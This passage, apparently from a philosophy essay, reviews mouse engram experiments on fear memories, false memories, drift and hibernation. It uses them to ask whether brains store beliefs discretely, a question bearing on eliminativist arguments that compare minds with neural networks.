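In a 2012 experiment by Liu and colleagues, mice froze in a safe box when light activated neurons labelled during shocks in another box. The effect was modest. The 12 mice in the main group froze for about 15 percent of the time under the light, whereas mice returned to the box where they received shocks typically freeze for about 60 percent. Freezing rose to about 25 percent when the researchers shortened the labelling period from two days to one, which labelled fewer irrelevant cells. It reached about 35 percent in another group that received light on both sides of the brain.

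Two of the control groups matter most here. Twelve mice explored the second box without any shocks and had a similar share of cells labelled, but light did not make them freeze. Five others had learned to fear one box, but their labelled cells were those active in a different, harmless one. Light did not make these mice freeze either, although they had a fear memory that it could have triggered. Activating one memory therefore did not activate the other, which is part of what functional discreteness requires.

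Steve Ramirez and colleagues then used the technique to give mice a false memory. Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories*, an annotated edition of their 2013 paper, describes how they labelled cells in the dentate gyrus that were active while mice explored a harmless box A. The next day they shocked the mice in box B while using light to reactivate the labelled cells. Afterwards the mice froze in box A, where they had never received a shock, but not in an unfamiliar box C. The researchers compared eight mice that had the light-sensitive protein with six that had only a fluorescent marker.

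The mice may have failed to freeze in box C only because it was new to them. In a second version, the mice therefore explored both A and C before the shocks, and only the cells from A received light. They again feared A but not C. This version used 11 mice, plus 12 controls that had only the marker and 9 that received no light.

This is stronger evidence than light-induced freezing, which shows only that the labelled cells can trigger a reaction. Here, activating the cells substituted for being in box A while the mouse learned to fear it, and the fear did not spread to box C. However, the fears of boxes A and B were not entirely independent. Mice with the false memory froze less in box B, where the shocks had really happened, than mice that had received no light. The researchers suggest that the two boxes competed as signals of the same shock.

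The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. There the cells for two boxes overlapped by 30 percent, compared with about 1 percent in the dentate gyrus. The researchers thought this overlap might explain the failure, according to RIKEN, a Japanese institute that took part in the work. If so, the separation found in the dentate gyrus disappears elsewhere in the hippocampus. But the rate of stimulation may have been the problem. The same laboratory later found that stimulating CA1 with light brought back memories at 4 flashes a second but not at 20, its usual rate.

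### A memory that survived amnesia

Drugs that block protein production shortly after learning cause amnesia. In 2015, an experiment led by Tomás Ryan in Tonegawa's laboratory cast doubt on the natural inference that the brain had never properly stored the memory. The researchers labelled cells in the dentate gyrus while mice received shocks in box B. Immediately afterwards, they injected some mice with anisomycin, which blocks protein production, and the others with salt water.

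In the mice that received salt water, the labelled cells had stronger synapses and more dendritic spines than their unlabelled neighbours. The drugged mice showed no such difference. A day after training, the drugged mice froze much less than the others in box B. The following day the researchers put all the mice in a different box and turned on the light, and the two groups froze equally. Back in box B a day later, the drugged mice still showed amnesia.

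The light did not cause freezing in mice that had never received shocks, or in mice in which the researchers had silenced part of the hippocampus during training, which kept the memory from forming properly. The light could therefore restore an existing fear but not create a new one. It also restored the fear when the researchers used a second drug, when they labelled cells in CA1 or the amygdala, and when they tested the mice eight days after training.

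The researchers found that, even without the stronger synapses, labelled cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to labelled cells further along the pathway than to unlabelled ones. They proposed that this pattern of connections stores the information and that strong synapses help the animal retrieve it. Ryan's *Where is the engram* suggests that changes in synaptic strength let an animal make a memory more or less accessible without losing it. In Grens's *Lost Memories Reactivated in Mice*, Tonegawa concludes that memories lost to amnesia "could simply be lost and inaccessible for recall".

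Other researchers have recovered memories that mice had forgotten without being given a drug. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, they labelled cells while 17-day-old mice learned to fear a box, something mice of that age later forget. Shining light on those cells made the animals freeze at 63 days. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* describes a memory that does not involve fear. Mice briefly saw where some objects were, but a day later they could no longer use that memory. Shining light on a pathway in the hippocampus made them again spend more time exploring the object that had been moved.

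Brains may differ less from Network A than these results suggest. Resetting Network A's weights would destroy everything it had learned, but the pattern of connections between brain cells is comparable to those weights, because a missing connection is much like a weight of zero. The recordings also compared groups of cells, so the average strength could have returned to normal while particular synapses stayed changed. The experiment shows more clearly that failure to recall a memory does not prove that it has gone.

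### Which of the active neurons matter

All four experiments treated the neurons active during learning as a single group. Clément Pouget and colleagues at ESPCI Paris divided them by when they were active. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* used a tool that labels a neuron only if it is active while a light is on. A computer tracked each mouse's posture and could turn the light on or off whenever the mouse froze. The researchers labelled cells in CA1 that were active at one of four times. A day later, they either activated those cells in a neutral box or silenced them in the original one.

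| Active during learning | Mice, activation | Did light cause freezing? | Mice, silencing | Did silencing reduce freezing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first shock | 12 | No | 12 | No |
| During shocks | 8 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| While the mouse froze | 14 | Yes | 6 | Yes |
| While it was not freezing | 8 | No | 7 | No |

The four groups had similar shares of labelled cells, so the difference was not due to how many cells the light activated. The effective cells also did not simply produce pain or freezing. When mice received a shock as soon as they entered the box, before they could learn anything about it, activating the cells from that moment had no effect a day later. The same was true of cells active while mice froze at a threat from above.

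ESPCI Paris' *How the hippocampus builds memory piece by piece* (2026) concludes that only some of the cells engaged in learning become memory cells. This helps the view that memories are discrete, because two experiences may both activate a cell that is not essential to either memory. Counting the cells active in both could therefore overstate how much the memories share, or understate it if the shared cells are the important ones.

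The results also make it harder to equate a memory with a set of cells. Cells active during the shocks and cells active during freezing hardly overlapped, yet silencing either group weakened the memory. During natural recall, none of the four groups was more active than the others, but unlike the other groups, the freezing cells still tended to fire together. An earlier study, *Orchestrated ensemble activities constitute a hippocampal memory engram*, had found smaller groups within an engram that seemed to carry different pieces of information. If a memory depends on how such groups fire together, knowing which cells are involved is not enough to identify the memory.

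Forming a memory and keeping it may require different cells. Silencing CA1 during the period before the shock impaired the memory the next day, but labelling the cells active in that period and silencing only those at recall did not.

### Engrams as mental files

A memory can change a lot and still be a memory of the same event. Andonovski explains this using mental files, an idea philosophers introduced to account for how people think about particular individuals. Suppose a woman meets a man at a party and thinks he is a dentist. She opens a mental file on him and enters "dentist". When she learns that he is a lawyer, she changes the entry but keeps the file, because the file is about the man she met rather than whoever fits the description.

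Andonovski argues that an engram is a file of this kind about an event. People divide experience into events without trying to, and they largely agree about where each begins and ends. The details of an event also tend to be remembered or forgotten together. In one study, people watched a film and then had to move in memory from one moment in it to a later one. The time they took depended more on how many events lay between the two moments than on how long that stretch of film was. This suggests that people search their memories event by event.

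He draws on hippocampal indexing theory to describe the file's physical structure. According to the theory, the sights, sounds and other features of an event produce a pattern of activity across the cortex, and a group of hippocampal cells becomes linked to that pattern. The group works like an index entry, which gives the location of something without containing it. Reactivating the group brings back much of the cortical pattern. The theory explains why activating 2 or 3 percent of the cells in a part of the hippocampus with light can bring back a memory, and why silencing the hippocampus prevents cortical cells that were active during learning from becoming active again.

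On this view, a memory's trace has two parts, a hippocampal index formed during a single event and a cortical record of what the event was like. The same cortical cells can represent the kitchen in memories of several dinners, but each dinner has its own index. The record of one dinner can lose a detail or gain a false one and still belong to that dinner.

This account challenges premise 2 of the parity argument, that distributed, superposed storage leaves no room for functionally discrete states. Andonovski argues that two records can partly overlap and still be distinct. He calls memories "discrete" if the memory system can identify each one and tell it apart from the others.

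A separate index for each memory falls short of functional discreteness. It could explain how a person recalls one dinner and not another, or loses access to just one of them. But it doesn't ensure that anyone could change the content of one memory without changing another. If the memories of two dinners share a representation of the kitchen, altering that representation may alter both memories. Also, in the usual form of indexing theory, the index is a pointer with no content of its own, whereas premise 1 requires a discrete state that has the content of the belief. Andonovski answers that the engram is the index and the record together. That gives the state content, but part of the state is then shared with other memories.

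The index may not be as stable as the comparison suggests, either. Cortical activity differs from one recall to the next, and Andonovski accepts that an index to it would have to change too. He thinks a core of the index may survive. In a mouse study he cites, the cortex became more important as a fear memory aged, but some hippocampal cells from the original learning remained necessary. If no core survives, he says, a chain of causes linking the earlier and later versions could make them the same engram. This is a reasonable account of what makes a memory the same over time, but an eliminativist could accept the chain and deny that it amounts to a discrete state.

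De Brigard argues instead that an engram is just a network's tendency to return to an earlier state when it receives the right cue. He doubts that the changes a single event makes to the network last, because the network is always in use for other things. Andonovski replies that such a tendency needs a lasting physical basis, and that without one De Brigard has in effect done away with engrams. Ramsey and colleagues had a similar disagreement with those who identified beliefs with Network A's dispositions. The experiments favour Andonovski, since they changed behaviour by acting on particular cells, but the memories they tested were mostly only days or weeks old.

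His account covers only memories of events. He takes no position on whether knowledge of facts requires engrams, so even if he is right, a belief about kangaroos might have no engram.

### Storage or only retrieval

Semon distinguished the engram from ecphory, its activation by a cue. Sarah Robins has asked whether experiments that activate or silence neurons with light can also separate the two, or whether they reveal something about retrieval but not where the memory is stored. The neurons might control recall of a memory stored elsewhere, as a switch controls a lamp.

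The fear memory in the 2012 experiment may well have been stored outside the hippocampal cells. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* describes one possibility, that these cells activate cells in the amygdala that store the link between the box and the shock. Liu and colleagues similarly thought that the cells in the dentate gyrus represented the box and that the complete fear memory formed in the amygdala. They also warned that the dentate gyrus cells might not be necessary for recall, since other parts of the hippocampus could take over.

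Killing neurons does not prove that a memory has been erased. In the 2009 experiment, the mice that lost their fear of the tone showed no sign of it for 12 days. But the amnesic mice in Ryan's experiment also failed repeated tests, even though light could still bring the memory back. Nobody can try the light on dead cells, so "erasure" may be too strong a word for the 2009 result.

Defenders of engrams have a good reply to part of this. Tonegawa, Pignatelli and colleagues (2015), in *Memory Engram Storage and Retrieval*, draw the same distinction and use engram techniques to separate storage from retrieval. The amnesic mice could not recall the memory in the ordinary way, but light still triggered it, so the brain must have stored something that it could not retrieve on its own. The controls without shocks show that this came from learning. This shows that the memory was still in the brain,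 but not that it was in the labelled cells.

The false-memory experiment supports a further reply. When the mouse learned fear while the cells from box A were active, it became afraid of box A. So the cells carried information about which box it was, though a pointer to details stored elsewhere would be enough for that.

How much this matters for belief depends on what counts as forgetting. If Henry could remember where his keys are only when a scientist shone a laser into his brain, most people would say that he had forgotten. By that standard, he could lose one memory and keep the rest if each had its own retrieval route. Ramsey and colleagues could object that this would make the routes discrete, but not the beliefs. Answering that objection would require changing what is stored and seeing what else changes.

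### Molecules, synapses or groups of cells

Philosophers call the physical thing that carries a piece of information its vehicle. The vehicle of a written sentence, for example, is ink on paper. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Caitlin Mace argues that neuroscience cannot yet identify the vehicle of a memory, and distinguishes two difficulties.

Nobody knows where a vehicle begins and ends. If researchers label a few more neurons, they may have a better picture of the same engram, or they may have picked out something else. In practice, the boundary depends on the labelling tool. In the experiments above, Liu and colleagues labelled fewer cells when they halved the labelling period, and the ESPCI researchers found smaller working groups of cells when they could label for seconds at a time.

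The other difficulty is that there are several candidates, and an experiment usually affects more than one of them. Light on a neuron changes its firing, its synapses and the chemistry inside it all at once. Mace and colleagues review the evidence for each:

- Synapses are the traditional candidate. Learning changes them in sea slugs, flies and mice, but no one has shown that they are the only place where the brain stores information.
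- Molecules inside cells, such as RNA or chemical marks on DNA, could outlast changes in synapses. Some memories survive when a caterpillar becomes a moth or a flatworm grows a new head. Researchers have also passed simple learned responses from one sea slug to another, apparently by means of RNA. Nobody has established how a cell would write or read such a code.
- Groups of neurons and the connections between them have the best support from experiments with light, but this model still needs an account of what changes within the group.

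Some researchers would include astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons, in the memory trace. The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) reports that a lack of tools has held back attempts to prove that astrocytes play a role in recall. Mace and colleagues accept that cells other than neurons can support memory, but find no direct causal evidence that any of these cells is a main store.

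Scientists normally settle such questions by finding the same thing with different methods. Mace thinks this fails for memory traces because scientists would first have to know what to look for. She therefore recommends a pragmatic attitude to claims about vehicles, the physical structures that carry memories. Her evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, since better tools have already narrowed the set of cells that matter. But her argument does count against the claim that each memory has its own trace, if a trace is meant to be a definite physical object.

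It counts less against functional discreteness. Breeders could show that peas inherit colour and shape separately long before anyone knew that genes consist of DNA. Similarly, researchers could show that an animal can lose one memory and keep another without knowing what either consists of. When a reader asked what the notion of representation adds to a causal account, Mace agreed that the causal organisation provides much of the real explanation.

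The comparison with neural networks still depends on where the brain stores memories. If it stores each memory in synaptic strengths, it is at least broadly like Network A. If it stores memories in molecules inside cells, the comparison fails, and Andonovski notes that such a store could more easily keep memories separate.

### Losing one memory while keeping another

The review *Engram neurons* lists experiments in the hippocampus, amygdala, prefrontal cortex and other brain regions in which silencing or killing engram cells disrupted the matching memory but left the animal able to learn new things. Together with the false-memory experiment, these results are good evidence that mice can gain, recall and lose access to some memories individually. They challenge the view that distributed storage always prevents this.

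These experiments do not show that memories in general have their own traces. The clearest cases come from the dentate gyrus, where memories of two boxes share few cells. The original experiments also used memories that differed about as much as a mouse's memories can, since one box was dangerous and the others were harmless. Inspector Clouseau's two beliefs, about the hotel and the train, both support the same conclusion. To test a comparable case, an experimenter would need a mouse with two separate reasons to fear a place, and would have to show which of them made it freeze.

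A memory's age may also affect how discrete it is. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, the growth of new neurons in the dentate gyrus gradually makes engrams there less specific, and mice begin to fear boxes that merely resemble the one they learned to fear. A memory might then be discrete in its first weeks and less so afterwards, which would make it harder to argue that beliefs people hold for decades are stored discretely.

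Memories that are separate in one brain region may not be separate in others. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* documents that a single memory involves cells in many regions, so two memories with different cells in the dentate gyrus could share many in the cortex. The view that memories are discrete is hardest to defend when two memories overlap heavily. To support it in that case, an experimenter would have to erase one memory and find the other unharmed.

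## The view that brains store memories in overlapping and shifting patterns

When a mouse learns to fear a box, cells in many regions of its brain are active, and most of the hippocampal cells active during learning are inactive when the mouse later remembers. Many of the synapses on those cells last only a few weeks. Findings like these make a strong case for premise 3 of the parity argument, that human long-term memory is stored in a distributed, superposed way. However, nearly all of the evidence comes from rodents, and most of it shows only that storage is distributed, not that it is superposed.

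### What Lashley's lesions showed

Lashley drew two principles from experiments in which he removed parts of rats' cortex. The first, mass action, is that how well an animal remembers depends on how much cortex it has left. The second, equipotentiality, is that any part of the cortex can do the work of any other. Later research has qualified both principles. *Mapping memory at scale* (Sierra, Ortega-Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) still treats his results as early evidence that memories are not local, because even large removals of cortex did not erase a specific memory.

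In his 1950 paper *In Search of the Engram*, Lashley argued that memories are spread out and also overlap. He thought the brain had too few spare cells to reserve some for each memory, so the neurons that keep a trace of one experience must also take part in countless other activities. This amounts to superposed storage, which he inferred from the shortage of spare cells and did not observe.

Neural networks often respond to damage much as Lashley's rats did. Removing a few connections from a network with distributed storage usually makes it slightly worse at many things rather than erasing one item completely. This resemblance is one reason psychologists took such networks seriously as models of memory.

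A memory whose parts are stored in separate places could produce the same results, though. A rat might find its way through a maze by ten cues, such as a smell at one corner and the feel of the floor at another, with each cue stored in its own patch of cortex. The more patches a surgeon removed, the more cues the rat would lose and the more mistakes it would make, whichever patches were removed, so Lashley would still have seen mass action. A lesion study of one maze also can't show whether two memories share tissue, because that requires two memories and a way to damage one of them.

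### Traces as tendencies of a network

The philosopher John Sutton argued in *Philosophy and Memory Traces* (1998) that the idea of superposed traces is much older than neural networks. He found it in Descartes, who thought that fluids called animal spirits flowed through pores in the brain. An experience opened certain pores, which afterwards opened more easily, so the spirits tended to take the same path again. Descartes also compared traces to folds in paper, and suggested that one fold could serve for all things that resemble each other. Critics such as Joseph Glanvill objected that so many motions in one brain would interfere with one another. Hooke's theory avoids this problem because it gives every idea its own place.

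Sutton holds that, between recalls, a memory is a tendency of the whole system to produce a certain pattern when prompted. Each experience adjusts a system that earlier experiences have already shaped, and each act of remembering rebuilds the pattern. Similarly, the two-weight network described earlier, with weights of 3 and 1, outputs 4 for the inputs (1, 1) without storing the number 4 anywhere.

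De Brigard's engram is also a tendency of this kind, but Sutton, unlike De Brigard, allows that the changes made by one event can last, mixed with the effects of other events. Neither philosopher uses his account to argue that people have no beliefs. Both accounts are still useful to the eliminativist, because if human traces all depend on the same connections, the objection that Ramsey and colleagues made to Network A's dispositions also applies to those traces.

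It is an empirical question whether memories do depend on the same connections. Both accounts describe what a superposed memory would be like, and they fit the way people mix up memories of similar events. But a system with separate records could also mix them up, for example by retrieving two records at once.

### One fear memory across the mouse brain

In the 2022 mapping study mentioned earlier, Dheeraj Roy and colleagues in Tonegawa's laboratory searched the whole mouse brain for a single memory. They trained mice to fear a box and examined 247 brain regions for neurons that had been active during learning. They combined these results with a map of the cells that became active again at recall, and identified 117 regions as likely to contain part of the engram. Experiments with light in some of these regions supported this finding.

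They then reactivated the labelled cells with a drug that acts on neurons carrying an artificial receptor for it. Sierra and colleagues report that reactivating cells in several regions at once produced stronger recall than reactivating those in any one region. This supports the hypothesis that an engram complex stores one memory as a unit.

The map is good evidence that storage is distributed, but it probably includes some regions that store nothing, because a shock also activates neurons by hurting the mouse, startling it and making it move. If switching on labelled cells works partly as a cue, as the recordings by Jou and colleagues suggest, then the result with several regions may also have another explanation, which is that switching on more cells provides a better cue.

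Sierra and colleagues add that silencing one group of engram cells can cause memory-related activity to shift to other parts of the network. If so, an experimenter who silences a group of cells and sees no effect cannot conclude that those cells had no role. Such shifts also make it harder to identify any one group of cells as the memory.

But Roy and colleagues mapped only one memory. To find out whether the fear memory shares its cells with other memories, researchers would have to map a second memory in the same animals.

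### Synapses and cells that come and go

If a memory were a fixed set of strengthened synapses, those synapses would have to last as long as the memory. In *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015) watched dendritic spines in the hippocampus of living mice and estimated that they last one to two weeks on average. At that rate, new spines would replace nearly all the old ones within about two to six weeks. Spines in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, tend to last longer.

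Spine turnover in the hippocampus alone does not show that memories outlast their synapses. Attardo and colleagues thought the hippocampus might lose memories after a few weeks because its synapses do not last, and that other regions might store older memories.

The cells in an engram change too, and much sooner. *Long-Term Memory Engrams From Development to Adulthood* (Yu and DeNardo, 2025) describes work by Tomé and colleagues, who combined a computer model with experiments on mice. Within hours of learning, some neurons in the dentate gyrus joined the engram and others dropped out. In the model, changes in excitatory synapses alone could produce this turnover, but the engram became selective only if inhibitory synapses also changed.

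Changes in which cells make up an engram may at first make it more discrete. Sierra and colleagues report that turnover of cells in the dentate gyrus predicts how specific a memory becomes, meaning how well the animal responds to the right situation and ignores others. The growth of new neurons later seems to blur engrams there, so later changes in membership may make the memory more general.

In a related phenomenon called representational drift, the neurons that respond to the same thing gradually change while behaviour stays the same. Yaniv Ziv and colleagues measured it in place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire mainly when an animal is in a particular spot (*Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, 2013). They fitted mice with tiny microscopes and followed thousands of neurons over several weeks as the animals repeatedly explored a familiar place.

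A different set of cells represented the place each day, and any two sets shared only about 15 to 25 percent of their cells. The cells that reappeared almost always responded to the same spot as before, and there were enough of them for the researchers to work out accurately where the mouse was, even weeks later.

These mice kept returning to the same place, so the visits themselves may have caused some of the change. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Carl Schoonover and colleagues recorded neurons in the part of the mouse cortex that first processes smells. They trained a computer program to identify smells from the first day's activity. After 32 days, the program did little better than chance on the same smells. Smelling an odour every day slowed the drift, so re-exposure was not its main cause.

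Both studies recorded which neurons fired, which doesn't directly measure stored memories. Firing is closer to a thought someone is having than to a belief they hold even when not thinking about it. The same stored connections could produce different firing on different days, for instance because some cells were more excitable.

### How a pattern can shift while a memory stays

It may seem impossible for the physical basis of a memory to change thoroughly without the memory changing, but the network with two weights shows how it can happen. Call its weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. To give the output 4 for the inputs (1, 1), it needs only

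*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 4.

Weights of 3 and 1 meet this condition, as do 2 and 2, or 5 and −1. The weights could drift among these pairs for years, and the network would still produce the right output.

The second item removes this freedom. To give the output 2 for the inputs (1, −1), the network also needs

*w*₁ − *w*₂ = 2.

Only the weights 3 and 1 satisfy both equations, so any change in the weights makes at least one answer wrong. In general, a network of this simple kind that correctly stores *k* items in *n* weights has at least *n* − *k* independent ways to change its weights without altering any answer. A network that stores ten items in a thousand weights has at least 990.

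If memories survive drift, either the brain has this kind of spare capacity or something repairs the errors as they occur. Spare capacity weakens the argument that stored items cannot be changed separately. The more weights a network has for each item, the easier it usually is to find a change that affects one item and leaves the others alone, provided the items differ enough.

Drift helps the eliminativist in another way. Ramsey and colleagues argued that different networks that "know" that dogs have fur have nothing in common that a theorist could describe. If the brain's stored connections also drift, the same may be true of one person's brain at two different times. Someone may believe from March to November that kangaroos are marsupials without any particular set of synapses supporting the belief throughout. Premise 1 of the parity argument is that a standing belief requires a lasting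 state, and in this case it is not obvious what that state would be.

Sierra and colleagues suggest that a memory persists because the brain can restore a recognisable pattern of relations between groups of cells, even as the cells in those groups change. Such a pattern could count as a lasting state for premise 1, but nobody has yet specified one precisely enough to tell whether it is the same pattern at two different times. Until someone does, an eliminativist can reasonably suspect that "the same pattern" means only that the animal still behaves in the same way.

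### Wiring a week after learning

Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and others used an electron microscope to study how learning changes the connections from CA3 to CA1, two neighbouring parts of the hippocampus (Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*). Mice received shocks in a box, and a drug given half an hour later caused the neurons that had been active to produce a permanent label that was visible under the microscope. About 9 percent of the cells in these areas were labelled, compared with about 2.5 percent in untrained mice that received the drug.

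A week later, the researchers reconstructed small blocks of tissue, each containing about 200,000 synapses. Labelled CA3 cells did not connect mainly to labelled CA1 cells, although this would be expected if cells that fire together had wired together. Labelled cells also had no more spines or axon terminals (the swellings from which an axon sends its signals) than unlabelled ones. The two groups differed in their multi-synaptic boutons. Most terminals contact a single spine, but these contact several, usually on different branches or cells.

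| One week after the shocks | Axons of labelled CA3 cells | Axons of unlabelled CA3 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-synaptic boutons | About 1.6 times as common | Used as the baseline |
| Share of these boutons that contact more than two spines | 26% | 11% |
| Most spines on one bouton | 6 | 4 |
| Share of terminals that contact unlabelled CA1 cells | About 85% | Similar |

Mice that had explored the same box without shocks showed none of these differences between labelled and unlabelled cells, so activity alone did not explain them. The sample was small, with three shocked mice and two unshocked mice.

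The spines that received signals from labelled axons were also about 1.3 times as large as others, whether or not the receiving cell was labelled. Larger spines tend to have stronger synapses, so learning about one box appears to have strengthened connections onto many cells that were not active at the time.

This helps explain why recall does not simply repeat the activity of learning. Uytiepo and colleagues cite Roy's mapping study, in which only 16 percent of the CA1 cells active during learning were active again at recall. If the cells active on one occasion belong to a wider circuit and have no special links to each other, a cue might activate a different set of cells in that circuit each time. The activity could then drift while the circuit stayed much the same.

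This result is hard to reconcile with an experiment, described by Yu and DeNardo, that used a fluorescent label for synapses between engram cells in the same pathway. Two days after learning, these connections were stronger than others. Uytiepo and colleagues suggest that cells active together may connect preferentially at first and lose that preference later, but they examined each brain only once, so they could not observe this change. Their results also raise a doubt about Ryan's proposal that the pattern of connections between engram cells stores the memory, although he measured that pattern in a different pathway.

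### Memory after artificial hibernation

Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues in Japan tested what happens to a memory when the brain quickly loses a large share of its synapses (*Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, 2026). Mice do not normally hibernate, but in 2020 Takeshi Sakurai's group found that switching on a certain set of neurons puts mice into a state very similar to hibernation.

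In one experiment, the researchers taught the mice that a particular setting meant a mild shock, and in another they taught them where to find sugar pellets in a maze, according to Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought*. The mice then hibernated for two days. Synapses in the hippocampus began to disappear within 30 minutes, and more than half were gone within 24 hours. Neurons fired about 70 percent less often than before, according to WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), a statement from Sakurai's institute at the University of Tsukuba.

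Large spines were as likely to disappear as small ones. This was unexpected, because neuroscientists had generally thought the largest spines were the most stable and so the best candidates for storing memories.

After hibernation, the mice still froze in the setting where they had received shocks, and they found the food in the maze as easily as before. In some tests their recall improved. The researchers also tracked place cells and found that the hippocampus still represented familiar surroundings as it had before. This suggests that the hippocampus kept its own information, and that the memories did not survive only because other brain regions took over.

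To see what had survived, the researchers put a fluorescent label on synapses between cells of the same engram and then examined the same tissue with an electron microscope. Multi-synaptic boutons and clusters of engram synapses had survived better than other arrangements. In these clusters, several spines close together on a branch receive signals from different axons that belong to the engram.

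Clusters are unlikely to have survived by luck. If each synapse had a 50% chance of disappearing, independently of its neighbours, a cluster of four would survive intact only one time in sixteen.

A comparison group provides the best evidence that these arrangements matter. Live Science describes mice that spent a long time under anaesthesia and received a substance that stops neurons from strengthening their synapses. They also lost many synapses, but unlike the hibernating mice, they lost the memory, and their clusters were badly disrupted. This suggests that memory depends more on which synapses an animal loses than on how many.

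However, the two groups differed in more than their clusters. Anaesthesia and hibernation are different states, and the substance may have harmed memory in some other way. Yu-Ju Lin, the first author, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News in *Long term memory loss secrets revealed with artificial hibernation* that the team had found a correlation between clusters and memory but had "not yet proven a causal link". To prove one, researchers would have to destroy the clusters and leave the other synapses intact.

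### Fixed synapses or a small durable core

The hibernation study is a serious problem for the idea that a memory consists of a large number of particular synapses that must all stay in place, because the memory survived the loss of half of them. But strengthened synapses could still matter when a memory forms. Kazumasa Tanaka, who led the research, told Live Science that he did not think the study counted against that idea.

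An experiment that Yu and DeNardo describe supports this distinction. Researchers taught mice to avoid part of a box, then used light within 20 minutes to stop spines from growing. The mice remembered poorly the next day. Doing the same during sleep later that day also impaired the memory, but doing it 24 hours after learning had no effect. Spine growth may therefore be needed for a day or so to establish a memory, and be less important afterwards.

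A memory could also survive the loss of connections without a special core. In a network with distributed storage, each item may depend on so many connections that losing half of them still leaves enough to produce the right answer. Lashley's rats could often still run the maze with part of their cortex missing. On this view, the surviving clusters may have played no part in preserving the memory.

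The researchers could test the mice only after they woke. *How memories may survive hibernation* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that the mice "rapidly lost and regrew half of the connections in their memory centers". Many spines reappeared at the same places on the same branches. The experiment therefore shows that the information survived the loss of the synapses, but it doesn't show that a mouse could have used the information while the synapses were missing.

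Something must have guided the regrowth. A few protected clusters might form a durable core that keeps enough of a memory for the brain to rebuild the rest around it. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reports that the researchers speak of a "core memory trace". The markings for each place on a branch might also have survived in another form, such as molecules left behind when the spine withdrew, in which case the clusters would be only part of the explanation.

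The electron-microscope study from the year before makes the idea of a core more plausible. Uytiepo and colleagues found that multi-synaptic boutons became more common on the axons of cells active during fear learning, and in the hibernation study, spines contacted by such boutons were more likely to survive. Two groups using different methods found the same unusual structure, but neither has shown that removing the boutons removes a memory.

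A small core would also support the view that memories are stored discretely. If each memory depended in the long run on a few clusters, many memories could have their own clusters even in a crowded hippocampus. Evidence against storage in fixed individual synapses would then become evidence for quite discrete storage at a slightly larger scale. Drift and turnover would mostly affect the inessential parts of a memory.

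### From distributed storage to superposed storage

Lashley's lesions, Roy's map and the hibernation study are all evidence that one memory is stored across many cells or connections. None of this work compared where two memories are stored, so the case for superposed storage, in which different memories share cells or connections, needs other evidence. The strength of that case depends on whether the sharing is of cells or of connections.

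The case that memories overlap is strong at the level of cells. Even the dentate gyrus has too few cells to reserve some for each memory. The shortage is probably worse in CA1, where Uytiepo and colleagues labelled about 9 percent of the cells after a single experience, although some of those cells may have no important role in the memory.

This does not settle whether memories share connections, because a neuron in CA1 has thousands of spines, and two memories could use the same neuron but different synapses on it. The comparison with Network A is about connections, so for that comparison, memories that shared every cell but no synapse would count as physically separate.

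The enlarged spines on unlabelled cells are the closest thing to direct evidence of shared connections. Those cells were not detectably active when the mouse learned about the box, yet the learning seems to have changed their inputs, and many of them presumably take part in other memories. However, Uytiepo and colleagues did not know whether the mice used those particular synapses for anything else.

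The stronger version of premise 3 says that changing one memory always disturbs unrelated ones. To establish it, researchers would have to alter the synapses of one memory and find that other memories had changed as well. Tanaka lists how different memories interact as one of the questions his group has yet to answer.

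## The view that beliefs do not need separate storage

Philosophers who reject premise 1 of the parity argument deny that a standing belief requires a functionally discrete state. If they are right, Henry would still have believed that his keys were in the refrigerator even if every human memory shared its connections with many others. Some argue that common sense implies nothing about how people store beliefs. Others identify a belief with a broad pattern in what a person is disposed to do, think and feel, which many kinds of storage could support.

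### Common sense and the inside of the head

Egan, who grants propositional modularity, objects to a step in the 1990 argument. Ramsey and colleagues observed that no distinct part of Network A represents any one proposition, and inferred that no such representation can be a cause of what the network does. That follows only if a representation must be a distinct part to cause anything. They needed to show that representations spread over many connections cause nothing, and they did not try to.

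Egan adds that beliefs could be causes even if a theory of networks never mentioned the states that underlie them. Scientists in one field often identify causes that look arbitrary in a more basic science. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a single thing although the chemical structure that carries it may have no discrete role in biochemistry. Biochemists traced that disease to one changed amino acid in the 1950s, so a recession is a clearer example. It consists of millions of decisions across a country, which a physicist would have no reason to group together, but economists can still ask whether the recession or a strike closed a particular factory.

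What ordinary people assume about beliefs is partly an empirical question. According to developmental research that Egan cites, by the age of six or seven children can explain what people do in terms of their beliefs and desires. Nothing suggests that they also think a cause must have a discrete structure behind it. Adults also treat beliefs as causes and largely agree about who believes what, but they share no view of the mechanism. Egan concludes that common sense assumes that beliefs are inner causes but assumes almost nothing about their form, a position she calls minimalism.

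Minimalism still allows common sense to be wrong about beliefs. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and mouth by remote control. The robot's own beliefs, if it has any, cause none of its behaviour. If most people were like this robot, explanations that cite their beliefs as causes of their behaviour would be false. Finding that people store their memories in overlapping connections would not show that they are like the robot.

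In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents eliminativists with a dilemma. On a weak reading, propositional modularity requires only that something in the head make beliefs discrete, meaningful and causal. Common sense may require this too, but a neural network might satisfy it. On a strong reading, the mind itself must work by manipulating separate, sentence-like items. Network A does not work that way, but Bogdan finds no evidence that common sense requires the mind to.

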